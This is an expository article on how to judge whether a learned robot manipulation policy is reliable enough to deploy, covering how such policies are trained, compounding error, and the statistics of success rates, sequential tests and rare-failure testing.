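# Judging whether a learned robot manipulation policy is reliable enough to deploy

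## What a learned manipulation policy is and what deploying one requires showing

A learned manipulation policy is a neural network that controls a robot, usually an arm with a gripper, while it grasps, moves and places objects. Engineers train the network on recordings of people performing the task instead of programming each motion by hand. The usual reason for this, given in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025), is that hand-built controllers are precise in structured settings but adapt poorly to new or unstructured tasks.

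Before such a robot works unattended or next to people, someone has to decide whether it is reliable enough. That decision requires evidence of how often the robot fails and how often a failure could hurt someone. This evidence is hard to get, because a robot can drop the part it is handling even when every metric computed from its network's outputs looks normal.

Suppose an arm picks metal parts from a bin and sets them in a tray 1,000 times in an eight-hour shift, or about once every 29 seconds. If its policy succeeds 99 percent of the time, somebody has to deal with ten failed picks a shift.

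### From camera images to motion

The inputs to a policy are images from one or more cameras, readings of the robot's joint positions and, in many systems, a written instruction such as "put the bracket in the tray". The output is an action chunk, a short sequence of future motions. Many current policies start out as a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, and engineers then train it further to output robot motions. The result is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write the mapping as

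$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

where $I_t$ stands for the images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction, $q_t$ for the joint readings and $A_t$ for a chunk of $H$ motions. The policy $\pi$ is a probability distribution over chunks, given the observation.

The robot need not execute the whole chunk. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a scheme in which the robot carries out the first few motions, the cameras take new images, and the policy computes another chunk, until the task is done or time runs out. One complete attempt is called a rollout. While the robot executes a chunk, it relies on images taken before the chunk was computed. π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, can control a robot at up to 50 motions a second. If the robot executes 25 motions at that rate before the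 next images come in, half a second may pass before the policy can correct for a part slipping from the gripper. Kadam and Parsa note that most VLAs also take only the current images as input and keep no record of earlier ones. The input to such a policy doesn't show that the gripper has just missed the same part twice.

The standard training method is behavioral cloning. As Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, define it, this is supervised learning on demonstrations. The recordings pair each observation with the motions that the demonstrator made next, and training adjusts the network to make those motions as probable as possible. For chunks of length $k$, it maximizes

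$$\sum_{(o_t,\,a_{t:t+k})} \log \pi(a_{t:t+k} \mid o_t)$$

over all recorded moments. The amount of data varies enormously, from 50 demonstrations per task in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, to about 10,000 hours of robot recordings for π0. The formula rewards resemblance to the demonstrator, and it has no term for whether the part ended up in the tray. Some developers add a later stage that does take outcomes into account. One such method, RECAP, trains on the robot's own attempts as well as on demonstrations, and according to Kadam and Parsa it roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest task its developers tried. Plain supervised training is still the default way to fit a VLA to a particular robot.

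Most recent policies generate the action chunk from random noise because a task often has several good solutions. Suppose half the demonstrators reached around an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A network that outputs the average of their motions would steer into the obstacle, while one that starts from random noise can produce either route.

For a diffusion policy, engineers add noise to a demonstrated chunk and train the network to estimate that noise from the corrupted chunk and the current observation. On the robot, the computer starts with pure noise (112 random numbers for 16 motions of a seven-joint arm) and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time until a usable motion remains. For flow matching, engineers draw a straight line from a noise sample $\epsilon$ to a demonstrated chunk $A$, pick a point $(1-s)\epsilon + sA$ on that line, with $s$ between 0 and 1, and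 train the network to output the direction $A - \epsilon$ from there. On the robot, the chunk begins as noise and moves along the predicted directions in a series of steps. Kadam and Parsa call flow matching the current default in frontier systems. Both methods refine all motions of a chunk in parallel, which takes less time than producing them one after another (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*).

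Random starting points also mean that two rollouts from the same scene can differ, though it is unclear by how much. Agia warns that such policies' actions can vary greatly from one moment to the next, while Lazzati and colleagues saw little sign of competing solutions in the diffusion policies they trained. The variation probably depends on the task and the demonstrations, so an evaluator has to measure it by repeating trials.

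### Why testing a policy is unlike testing an image classifier

An image classifier is fairly easy to test. A tester collects photographs not used in training, labels them and counts the classifier's errors. The classifier's output for one photograph has no effect on the next.

A robot's motions, by contrast, change the scene and therefore the next images. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe this as a closed loop and add that completing a task depends on physical effects, however plausible the sequence of actions looks. A gripper that closes a centimeter too far to the left nudges the part, and the next image may show it at an angle that no demonstrator produced. The policy has little training data for such a scene, so its next error tends to be larger, a process called compounding error.

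A small calculation shows how much can hang on it. Suppose that the policy of the invented arm adds an error $e$ of 0.01 millimeters at every control step, and that policy and robot together multiply any existing deviation by a factor $\lambda$ per step. After $T$ steps the deviation is

$$e\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{T-1})$$

With $T = 50$ and the same error per step $e$, the arm ends up 0.1 millimeters off when $\lambda = 0.9$, 0.5 millimeters off when $\lambda = 1$, and 11.6 millimeters off when $\lambda = 1.1$, which is enough to miss a small part. Comparing the policy's output with recorded demonstrations estimates $e$, but $\lambda$ can be observed only when the robot moves.

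*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyzes this exponential case mathematically and argues that action chunks help because they stabilize the loop. Lazzati and colleagues agree that chunks reduce compounding error, but their experiments suggest that learning to predict whole chunks also makes a policy more robust because it then behaves like a group of slightly different policies. Chunks do not eliminate the problem, however. When Zhang and colleagues tested four policies in simulation and on a two-armed robot, the recurring failures were near-miss grasps, premature releases and gradual drift during long tasks. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which used a low-cost arm, ACT, a small policy that learns one task at a time, had a recovery rate of only 6.45 percent after a failure.

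The robot's own compounding errors lead it into unfamiliar situations during a rollout. Changes in the workplace, such as low afternoon sun, a new batch of parts or a bumped camera, can also do this. A difference between the situations in the training or test data and those at work is called distribution shift. Kadam and Parsa cite a test of π0 and OpenVLA, another widely used VLA. Both succeed more than 90 percent of the time on the standard LIBERO tasks, but their success rates dropped to 0 percent when the testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions.

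Another difficulty is that nobody has written down what the network should do. With ordinary control software, an engineer can compare the code with a requirement such as "open the gripper only when the part is over the tray". Demonstrations show good behavior without stating what makes it good, and no identifiable part of the network corresponds to the gripper rule. Software testers call the difficulty of deciding automatically whether an output is correct the test oracle problem. As Valle, Ali and colleagues (2026) explain in *MANGO*, robot benchmarks mostly get around this problem by checking only how the scene looks at the end, which can count faulty behavior as a success. In many of the successes in their earlier studies, the robot had dropped the object outside the cabinet, next to the door, and then pushed it in by closing the door.

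### Failed tasks and hazardous events

A task failure is a rollout that does not meet the stated success criterion. The invented arm fails when its gripper misses a part or when it sets a part in the wrong slot of the tray. A hazardous event is an outcome that could injure someone or cause serious damage. The arm might swing into the forearm of a worker who is reaching into the bin, or drop a heavy part on someone's foot. The same mistake by the network can cause either one. Releasing a part too early wastes a few seconds if the arm is over the tray but may break a bone if it is over someone's foot.

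Reliability concerns how often the robot does its job, and safety concerns whether the risk of harm stays within stated limits. It makes sense to assess the two separately, as Gao and colleagues do, because a robot can have one without the other. An arm that completes 999 picks in 1,000 is reliable, but it is unsafe if it passes close to a worker's head at full speed. A slow, light arm inside a fence that misses every fourth pick is unreliable, but it only wastes time.

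Measurements also show the gap between task success and safety. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replayed simulated rollouts and checked them against physical limits, such as 200 newtons of contact force or 15 degrees of tilt for an object being carried. Fifteen policies had success rates above 90 percent on LIBERO but still broke at least one limit in 18 to 28 percent of rollouts. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 had a success rate 24.8 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's, but it stayed within the limits in 72.0 percent of rollouts, compared with 77.4 percent for OpenVLA. The limits are proxies and the simulated scenes contain no people, so these percentages are not rates of hazardous events, but they do show that a policy's safety can't be inferred from its success rate.

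Safety can also change independently of task success. In *SafeLoop*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a program that predicts collisions of the robot's body separately from mishaps with objects, such as drops, and backs the arm away when the risk is high. The program cut hazard cases by roughly 70 percent while task success held steady.

### What a deployment claim has to state

A usable reliability claim has roughly this form: in this operating domain, this robot running this version of the policy fails at most so many times per thousand tasks and causes at most so many hazardous events per hour. "The policy is 95 percent reliable" is not usable because it doesn't specify the parts, the robot or the kind of failure. The operating domain is the stated range of objects, layouts, lighting, people and instructions that the claim covers. For the invented arm, the claim might read: with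 these twelve types of bracket, under the hall's artificial light, with workers near the bin only to exchange it, this arm running version 3 of its policy fails at most 5 times per 1,000 picks and causes at most one hazardous event per 10,000 hours.

The claim includes each element because changing it can invalidate the measured success rate. The claim should spell out the domain because a small change of layout cut success from 90 percent to zero. It should specify the robot, down to the camera mount, because in another set of tests that Kadam and Parsa review, a different camera viewpoint or starting pose cut success from about 95 percent to under 30 percent. It should also give the policy's version because further training changes the network and may make it worse on some parts, so the old trials no longer describe the policy in use.

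Failures are counted per pick, but hazardous events are more naturally counted per hour, because exposure to a moving arm also builds up between picks. The limits also differ greatly in scale. For the invented arm, one hazardous event in 10,000 hours means one in 1,250 shifts, or 1.25 million picks. A test of 1,000 picks is informative about a limit of 5 failures per 1,000 picks but gives almost no evidence about a limit of one hazardous event per 1.25 million.

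Three kinds of evidence can bear on such a claim. Failure rates come from counting outcomes, in trials or at work, and are the only kind already expressed in the units of the claim. Internal diagnostics are numbers computed from the network, such as its average error on recordings kept out of training, or a warning score that a program derives from the network's internal activity during a rollout. They take little effort to obtain and can be available before a failure happens, but their link to what happens on the robot has to be shown separately. *SAFECAST* (2026) points out that in one common design, the warning thresholds are dependable only if the rollouts used to set them resemble those at work. Visual checks are judgments by a person or a vision-language model about what the robot did. For instance, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that detects success and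 failure from raw video, where earlier versions relied on still images. A visual check can catch the part that the closing door pushed into the cabinet, but is less likely to catch excessive force, which may leave no visible trace.

Any of these can be evidence of capability, meaning that the robot can do the task at all, without being evidence for deployment, which depends on how often it fails across the whole operating domain. Agia also separates demonstrated capability from reliability, and judges that today's most capable policies fall well short of human-level reliability. The two are easiest to confuse in demonstration videos. Suppose the invented arm succeeds 96 percent of the time, the figure that Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) gives for a factory pilot. It then fails 40 times a shift. If its failures are independent,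 it will still complete 20 picks in a row without a mistake on 44 percent of attempts, so filming a flawless run would rarely take more than a few tries.

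## Measuring a success rate on the robot

The most direct way to measure how often a policy succeeds is to run it many times and count the successes. The measured rate depends heavily on how the testers choose, run and score the trials. Even a careful count is consistent with a range of true success rates, and that range is wide when there are few trials.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025), from Toyota Research Institute, is one of the more thorough published examples. It examines whether pretraining on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations produces better policies than training from scratch on a single task. For each combination of task, policy and test condition, the team ran 50 rollouts on real two-armed robots and 200 in simulation. The study was designed to compare training methods, so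 a deployment test would need some changes, but most of the steps carry over.

### From the success criterion to the checked label

Testers write down what counts as a success before anyone sees a rollout. For the invented arm, the criterion might be that the bracket lies flat and undamaged in its assigned slot within 29 seconds, and that nobody has touched the arm or the bin. The criterion has to describe the result rather than the motions, because a robot can go through every motion of washing a cup and still leave it dirty (an example from Gao and colleagues). It also helps to decide in advance what makes a trial void, such as a camera cable coming loose, because a team that decides this afterwards can easily talk itself into discarding failures.

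The time limit can greatly change the measured success rate. Toyota's operators ended a rollout only when the robot had succeeded, behaved dangerously, or gone for a while without progress, so a policy could miss, try again and eventually succeed. When Barreiros and colleagues applied the stricter timeout from their simulations to the same real rollouts, the success rate of the single-task policy for turning a mug upright fell from 84 to 46 percent, and the rate for placing a kiwi in the middle of the table fell from 44 to 20 percent. If an arm has 29 seconds per pick in deployment, a success that takes a minute is useless, so the success criterion should include that time limit.

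Next, the testers choose the starting conditions. For a deployment claim, these should be a random sample from the operating domain, because people tend to lay parts out neatly when they choose the arrangement themselves. The testers of the invented arm could use random numbers to pick the type of bracket, how full the bin is and which shift's lighting is on, in the proportions that occur in the hall.

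The Toyota success rates can't serve as deployment rates because the team deliberately made its tasks hard, aiming for about 50 percent success, where differences between policies show up best. The team also tested the policies with unfamiliar objects and on unfamiliar robot stations, but it chose changes that were easy to set up and avoided those that would make most starting conditions fail. These choices make sense for comparing methods, but the results give little idea of how badly a policy would do under the worst changes a workplace might bring.

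If the test covers several policies, the order in which they run matters too. Toyota's evaluators set up one starting condition, ran every policy from it once in random order, and then moved on to the next condition. Slow changes, such as in the room's lighting, then affect all policies about equally. The evaluators also didn't know which policy was running. Someone who knows, and hopes the new version wins, may place the part a little more conveniently or wait a little longer before giving up on a rollout. A team with only one candidate can get some of the same protection by mixing in rollouts of the previous version.

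Somebody has to restore the scene between rollouts. Toyota's operators looked at a live camera image overlaid on a picture of the desired scene and moved the objects until the two matched. This worked well for objects lying flat on the table and less well for tall ones, which the overlay distorts. Operators typically erred by misplacing objects, using similar but wrong ones, or forgetting some. Food, liquids and anything the robot cuts up were particularly awkward to reset.

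The evaluators then score the rollout, preferably with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about milestones and mistakes. Toyota's rubric for slicing an apple had 14 milestones, from grasping the apple to putting the sheathed knife back in its holder. The robot's task-completion score is the share of milestones it reaches, so a robot that drops the knife at the end scores higher than one that never moves.

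The last step is to check the labels. At Toyota, people who had not run the robots rescored about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 real rollouts. They found discrepancies of 2.31 percent on success and 6.25 percent on the rubric questions. Barreiros and colleagues also compared the recorded successes with those implied by the rubric answers, and corrected five rollouts.

A discrepancy of 2.31 percent is harmless when policies succeed half the time, but it would swamp the result for a good policy. Suppose the invented arm truly fails on 1 percent of picks, and scorers mislabel 2.31 percent of successes and 2.31 percent of failures. The recorded failure rate is then

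$$0.01 \times 0.9769 + 0.99 \times 0.0231 \approx 0.033$$

or 33 failures per shift, when the arm really fails ten times. Lenient scorers would err in the other direction and overlook real failures. At high success rates, a second person should probably review every recorded failure and a good share of the successes.

### What 48 successes in 50 trials support

Suppose the arm succeeds in 48 of 50 such trials, or 96 percent. Another 50 trials might well give 45 successes, or 50. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true success rates that are consistent with the result.

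The textbook interval takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts about two standard errors. It behaves badly near 100 percent. For 48 in 50 its upper end is 101.4 percent, and for 20 in 20 its width is zero, as if twenty trials had proved perfection. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true rate $p$ that lies close enough to the observed rate $\hat{p}$, where the standard error comes from $p$ itself:

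$$|\hat{p} - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of trials, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. Solving for $p$ gives the two ends of this interval, which Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, recommends for reporting a single rate:

$$\frac{1}{1 + z^2/n}\left[\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\,\right]$$

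With $n = 50$ and $\hat{p} = 0.96$, the bracket is $0.9984 \pm 0.0665$ and the divisor $1 + z^2/n$ is 1.0768, so the interval runs from 86.5 to 98.9 percent. The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of trials with the same observed rate and converts the results to failures per 1,000-pick shift.

| Successes | 95 percent interval for the success rate | Failures per shift of the invented arm |
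|---|---|---|
| 24 in 25 | 80.5 to 99.3 percent | 7 to 195 |
| 48 in 50 | 86.5 to 98.9 percent | 11 to 135 |
| 480 in 500 | 93.9 to 97.4 percent | 26 to 61 |
| 4,800 in 5,000 | 95.4 to 96.5 percent | 35 to 46 |

A worker could look after the arm alongside other work if it failed 11 times a shift, but 135 failures would require someone to step in every three or four minutes. Fifty trials aren't enough to tell these two failure rates apart, even though Toyota's unusually careful study used the same number of hardware rollouts. Running 500 trials would narrow the interval around the measured success rate only by a factor of about three, and would take a little over eight hours at one minute per rollout, including the reset.

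Fifty trials can still be enough to reject a claim. The claim in the earlier example allowed at most 5 failures per 1,000 picks, but the interval for 48 successes in 50 trials starts at 11 failures per 1,000. Confirming such a claim takes far more trials than refuting it.

A perfect test score is also compatible with many failures in use. If the true success rate were 83.2 percent, 20 successes in 20 trials would still happen 2.5 percent of the time, since $0.832^{20} \approx 0.025$. That makes 83.2 percent the lower end of an exact two-sided 95 percent interval, so the hypothetical arm might still fail up to 168 times a shift after succeeding on all 20 test picks.

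To show their uncertainty, Toyota's researchers instead assume at first that all success rates are equally likely, update that assumption with the observed successes and failures, and plot the whole resulting distribution. For 48 successes in 50 trials, the central 95 percent of that distribution runs from 86.5 to 98.8 percent, so the choice between the two methods hardly matters here.

### Telling two versions apart

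Developers often want to know whether a new version is better than the old one. This takes more trials than measuring one rate, because both results are uncertain. Suppose that the true rates are 60 and 70 percent, and that the testers accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where there is none and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the real one. The usual formula for the number of trials per policy is

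$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two rates. With 0.6 and 0.7 it gives about 356 trials per policy, or 712 rollouts in all.

Pairing reduces the number of rollouts needed to compare two policies. If both policies start from the same arrangement of parts, as in Toyota's bundles, easy and hard arrangements affect both alike, and only the arrangements on which one succeeds and the other fails give information about the difference in success rate. By Abuelsamen's formula for this design, distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes 233 pairs, or 466 rollouts, if the outcomes differ on 30 percent of arrangements. The 30 percent is a guess, as Abuelsamen acknowledges, because papers don't report how often outcomes differ. If they differ about as often as they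 would by chance, pairing doesn't reduce the number of rollouts.

Most robot experiments are much smaller. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) write in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that researchers usually run 10 to 60 trials per setting, because people have to reset the scene and large policies run slowly. Abuelsamen calculates that with 20 trials per policy, even a difference of twenty percentage points is not statistically distinguishable. Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise, and their own results make this plausible. With 200 simulated rollouts per policy, the policies that were pretrained and then fine-tuned were significantly better on only 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, although they were clearly better when the team pooled the tasks.

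### Stopping early

An ordinary statistical test is not valid if the tester checks the results as they come in and stops once they look good, which is tempting because trials are expensive. The test's 5 percent risk of a false finding applies to one look after a number of trials fixed beforehand. The measured difference between two equally good policies fluctuates by chance, and each additional look is another opportunity to mistake a fluctuation for a real difference. Someone who looks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first "significant" result has about a 14 percent risk of a false finding. Adding trials after a disappointing result and running the test again also raises the risk. Statisticians call such practices p-hacking, and they often happen without bad intent.

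A sequential test is designed for repeated looks at the results. In STEP, which Snyder and colleagues developed in 2025, the evaluator sets the acceptable risk of a false finding, here 5 percent, and the maximum number of trials. A computer then works out which combinations of successes for the two policies justify stopping at each point in the test. It spreads the risk over all the looks, so that the total stays below 5 percent whatever the true success rates are. After each pair of rollouts, the evaluator either declares one policy better or continues. If the trials run out before either policy is declared better, the test ends without a verdict. STEP needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential tests, with the largest reduction for policies of similar quality, which take the most trials to tell apart.

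STEP works only with success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced a test called N-SCORE that also accepts task-progress scores between 0 and 1. It works like a bet against the claim that the new policy is no better than the old one. The evaluator starts with a stake of $X_0 = 1$ and updates it after each pair of rollouts:

$$X_{n+1} = \bigl(1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\bigr)\,X_n$$

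The $r$ values are the two scores, and $\xi$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the stake at risk. The evaluator's computer sets $\xi$ using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the stake does not grow on average, however $\xi$ is set. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 percent. The evaluator can therefore check after every trial and stop when the stake reaches 20, while keeping the risk of a false finding to at most 5 percent.

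With $\xi = 0.5$, for example, the stake grows by half each time the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, and halves in the opposite case. Eight favorable pairs with no unfavorable ones bring it to 25.6. A pair in which both policies fail leaves the stake unchanged if the only scores are 0 and 1, but can change it if the scores measure progress. If the new policy places the part badly, scoring 0.8, and the old one never grasps it, scoring 0, the stake grows by 40 percent.

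Snyder and colleagues reran the Toyota comparisons on the recorded data and found that they could have used far fewer rollouts. Five long tasks on real robots had taken 500 rollouts. STEP, using success and failure, would have needed 376, and N-SCORE, using progress scores, 286. In simulation, the original comparisons had taken 2,000 rollouts, while STEP would have needed 1,280 and N-SCORE 598. This last result is the basis for the headline figure of up to 70 percent fewer trials than a fixed-size test. Progress scores also settled more comparisons. For slicing an apple and cleaning a litter box, the comparisons were still undecided after 50 trials per policy using success and failure, but were settled after 29 and 36 using progress scores. The savings depend on the Toyota team's original choice of 50 rollouts per policy on real robots and 200 in simulation. The team had picked these as round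 numbers, so other test plans may save less.

A high progress score does not imply a high success rate, however. Abuelsamen cites a test in which a policy picked up the spatula and flipped the pancake in every attempt, yet its overall success rate was below 20 percent. A new version of the invented arm's policy might grasp more parts but also release more of them early, which could raise its progress score while more picks fail. Progress scores help testers decide quickly which version to pursue, but testers still need the success rate to support a deployment claim, because that claim depends on how many picks fail.

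Stopping a test early also affects the interval, because the Wilson formula assumes that the number of trials didn't depend on the results. For tests that stop early, Abuelsamen recommends a confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval that remains valid at every point in the test.

### Why a ranking gives no failure rate

General-purpose policies also need testing in many different places, which no single laboratory can do. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of seven universities that share the work, all using the same type of arm. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies and receives only their network addresses. The evaluator then arranges any scene, writes any instruction, and runs both policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. Afterwards, the evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which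 was better and explains why. Because the evaluator sees only network addresses and the policies' developers don't choose the tasks, neither can easily bias the result.

The network collected 612 paired comparisons of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, the team also ran all seven policies on all the tasks, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. The ranking from paired comparisons was closer to this exhaustive ranking than one from a conventional test at a single site.

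For a deployment decision, though, the ranking is of limited use. The standard way to turn paired preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and sets

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between the policies' abilities, so the predicted preferences would not change if every policy's ability rose by the same amount. If policy A fails on 10 percent of picks, policy B fails on 20 percent, and evaluators prefer whichever one succeeds, then A wins 69 percent of the comparisons that have a winner. A also wins 69 percent if it fails on 80 percent of picks and B fails on 90 percent. On the invented arm, the better policy would fail 100 times a shift in the first case and 800 times in the second.

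Atreya and colleagues extended the model to let tasks differ in difficulty and policies have strengths on particular tasks, but they still fit it only to preferences. The progress scores give some information about absolute performance, but only on the mix of tasks the evaluators chose to try, which doesn't match the operating domain of any actual deployment. *RoboColosseum* (2026) adds that such an open-ended design makes it difficult to change one factor at a time, such as the lighting, and measure its effect.

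The ranking also needs its own measure of uncertainty. Abuelsamen points out that RoboArena reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. The data can still support firm comparisons. Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to the progress scores of four of the policies and could tell all four apart.

### What the interval leaves out

Every interval so far assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Real trials often aren't independent. Suppose the testers of the invented arm fill the bin ten times and run 50 picks from each filling. If the parts are badly tangled in one filling, many of its picks will fail. A common correction divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials per group and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. With $m = 50$ and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1,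 the 500 trials give only as much information as about 85 independent ones. A 96 percent success rate is then compatible with 15 to 105 failures a shift, compared with 26 to 61 in the table. Sequential tests have the same problem because their guarantees also assume independence.

If the claim covers parts that the policy has never seen, the uncertainty also depends on how many different parts are tested. Abuelsamen estimates that testing 20 new objects with five trials each leaves an uncertainty of roughly 20 percentage points either way, and that reducing it to 10 points takes about 93 objects. Of the 40 papers in his survey that state how many unseen objects they used, half used ten or fewer. The claim for the invented arm covers only twelve types of bracket, so its testers can try all twelve.

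Testing several networks and reporting only the best result also tends to overstate the success rate. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages. *SuperSuit* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a wearable device for recording demonstrations, reports each success rate as the best of three checkpoints, with 20 rollouts each. The paper notes that its Wilson intervals ignore this selection. If three checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80 percent, the best of three 20-trial results will average about 87 percent. On the invented arm, that average would imply 127 failures a shift when the real number is 200. A team can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint with one set of trials and measuring its success rate with a fresh set.

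The interval also describes only the network that the team tested. Training is partly random, so a second run on the same data can produce a better or worse policy. Barreiros and colleagues list this as a limitation because it weakens conclusions about training methods. It matters less to someone deploying one fixed version, at least until they update it.

Published results often omit the number of trials, which readers need to compute an interval. Abuelsamen's October 2026 survey covers 113 papers on learned manipulation with dexterous hands. Of the 89 that report experiments on a real robot, 19 never give the number of trials. Where papers give a count for each task or condition, the most common is ten. The survey may have missed some counts, and papers on robots with simple grippers may report them more or less often. Still, a success rate without a trial count is of almost no use for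 a deployment decision, because 90 percent could mean 9 in 10 or 900 in 1,000.

Success criteria also differ. Of the 113 papers, 98 state one, and no two are the same. One grasping paper requires the robot to hold the object 10 centimeters above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires only half a second in simulation. In one study of turning objects in the hand, the testers measure the error when the controller predicts that it has finished, so the policy can influence its own score. Another paper scores its rollouts under two sets of thresholds, and the success rate can differ by nearly 20 percentage points between them. A difference between two policies' published success rates may therefore reflect little more than different definitions of success, and someone choosing between them would do better to run both on the same parts under one criterion.

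## Rare failures, test hours and records from working robots

A success rate that looks high in a laboratory can mean frequent interruptions at work. At 96 percent, the hypothetical arm fails 40 times a shift, or about once every 12 minutes. If a worker needs two minutes to walk over, clear the part and restart the arm, the failures take up 80 minutes of working time each shift. At 99 percent the arm fails about every 48 minutes, at 99.9 percent once a shift, and at 99.99 percent once in ten shifts.

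Long tasks are harder still. If a task has 50 steps, and each step independently succeeds 99 percent of the time, the robot completes the whole task in about 60 percent of attempts ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$). To complete 99 percent of attempts, it would need a success rate of about 99.98 percent on every step.

Real steps are probably not independent. If bad lighting spoils many steps of the same attempt, the failures are concentrated in fewer attempts, so more attempts succeed. The same step rates could produce a success rate for the whole task anywhere from 50 percent, if no two failures occur in the same attempt, to 99 percent, if the failures always coincide. Testers therefore have to measure the whole task as well as the individual steps.

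### What a run without failures supports

Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a run is $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to reject every value of $p$ for which a flawless run would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

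$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95 percent confidence, $n$ trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most about $3/n$. (The rule puts the whole 5 percent on one side, so it is a little less strict than the two-sided interval used earlier for 20 successes in 20 trials.)

To support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100, testers need 300 trials without a failure. The hypothetical arm can complete these in two and a half hours if nobody has to reset the scene. A claim of at most 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 trials without a failure, which takes 30 full shifts.

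A policy has to fail much less often than the claimed limit to have a good chance of passing such a test. An arm with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 will get through 300 picks without a failure only 5 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance of passing, its true failure rate would have to be about 1 in 2,850. Testers can instead allow a few failures, as long as they fix the number of trials beforehand. Allowing one failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and allowing two raises it to about 6.3, so a test that allows two failures needs about 630 picks to support the same limit of 1 in 100.

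The same reasoning applies to hazardous events per hour if they happen at a constant rate $\lambda$. The chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and setting this to 0.05 gives $\lambda \approx 3/T$. A claim of at most one hazardous event per million hours therefore needs about 3 million hours without one. That would take a single robot running day and night 342 years, or a hundred robots almost three and a half. The claim for the invented arm, one hazardous event per 10,000 hours, needs 30,000 hours, which is about ten years at one shift a day.

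These hours count only if a hazardous event could have happened in them. Suppose workers reach into the arm's bin for 1 percent of the working time. Then 30,000 hours of normal production include only 300 hours in which the arm could hit a forearm, and a test of the same length in an empty hall provides no evidence about such collisions. Testers also have to notice the events. Counting only injuries would miss an arm that swings through the space where somebody was standing a minute earlier.

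### Why testing can't reach the lowest rates

Aircraft software engineers have faced the same problem. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, for which the tolerable failure rate may be as low as one per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take 342 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

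Butler and Finelli then considered whether developers could shorten testing by fixing each fault as they find it, plotting the growing intervals between failures, and extrapolating the curve. This doesn't help much at very low failure rates, because each remaining fault shows up so rarely that establishing the curve takes about as long as a direct test.

Another way is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one in 10 billion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing by testing that joint failures are that rare would require testing the combined system for as long as before. The objection seems at least as serious for a robot with two networks trained on the same demonstrations, since glare on a metal part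 could easily make both fail.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. Suppose the observer starts with no opinion and treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After $T$ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another $t$ hours is

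$$\int_0^\infty T e^{-\lambda T}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

With $t = T$ this is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure justify only 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be failure-free. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including the record of earlier products, the quality of the development process and mathematical proof. They thought that each could support moderate claims of reliability, but that even together they could not support the extreme ones.

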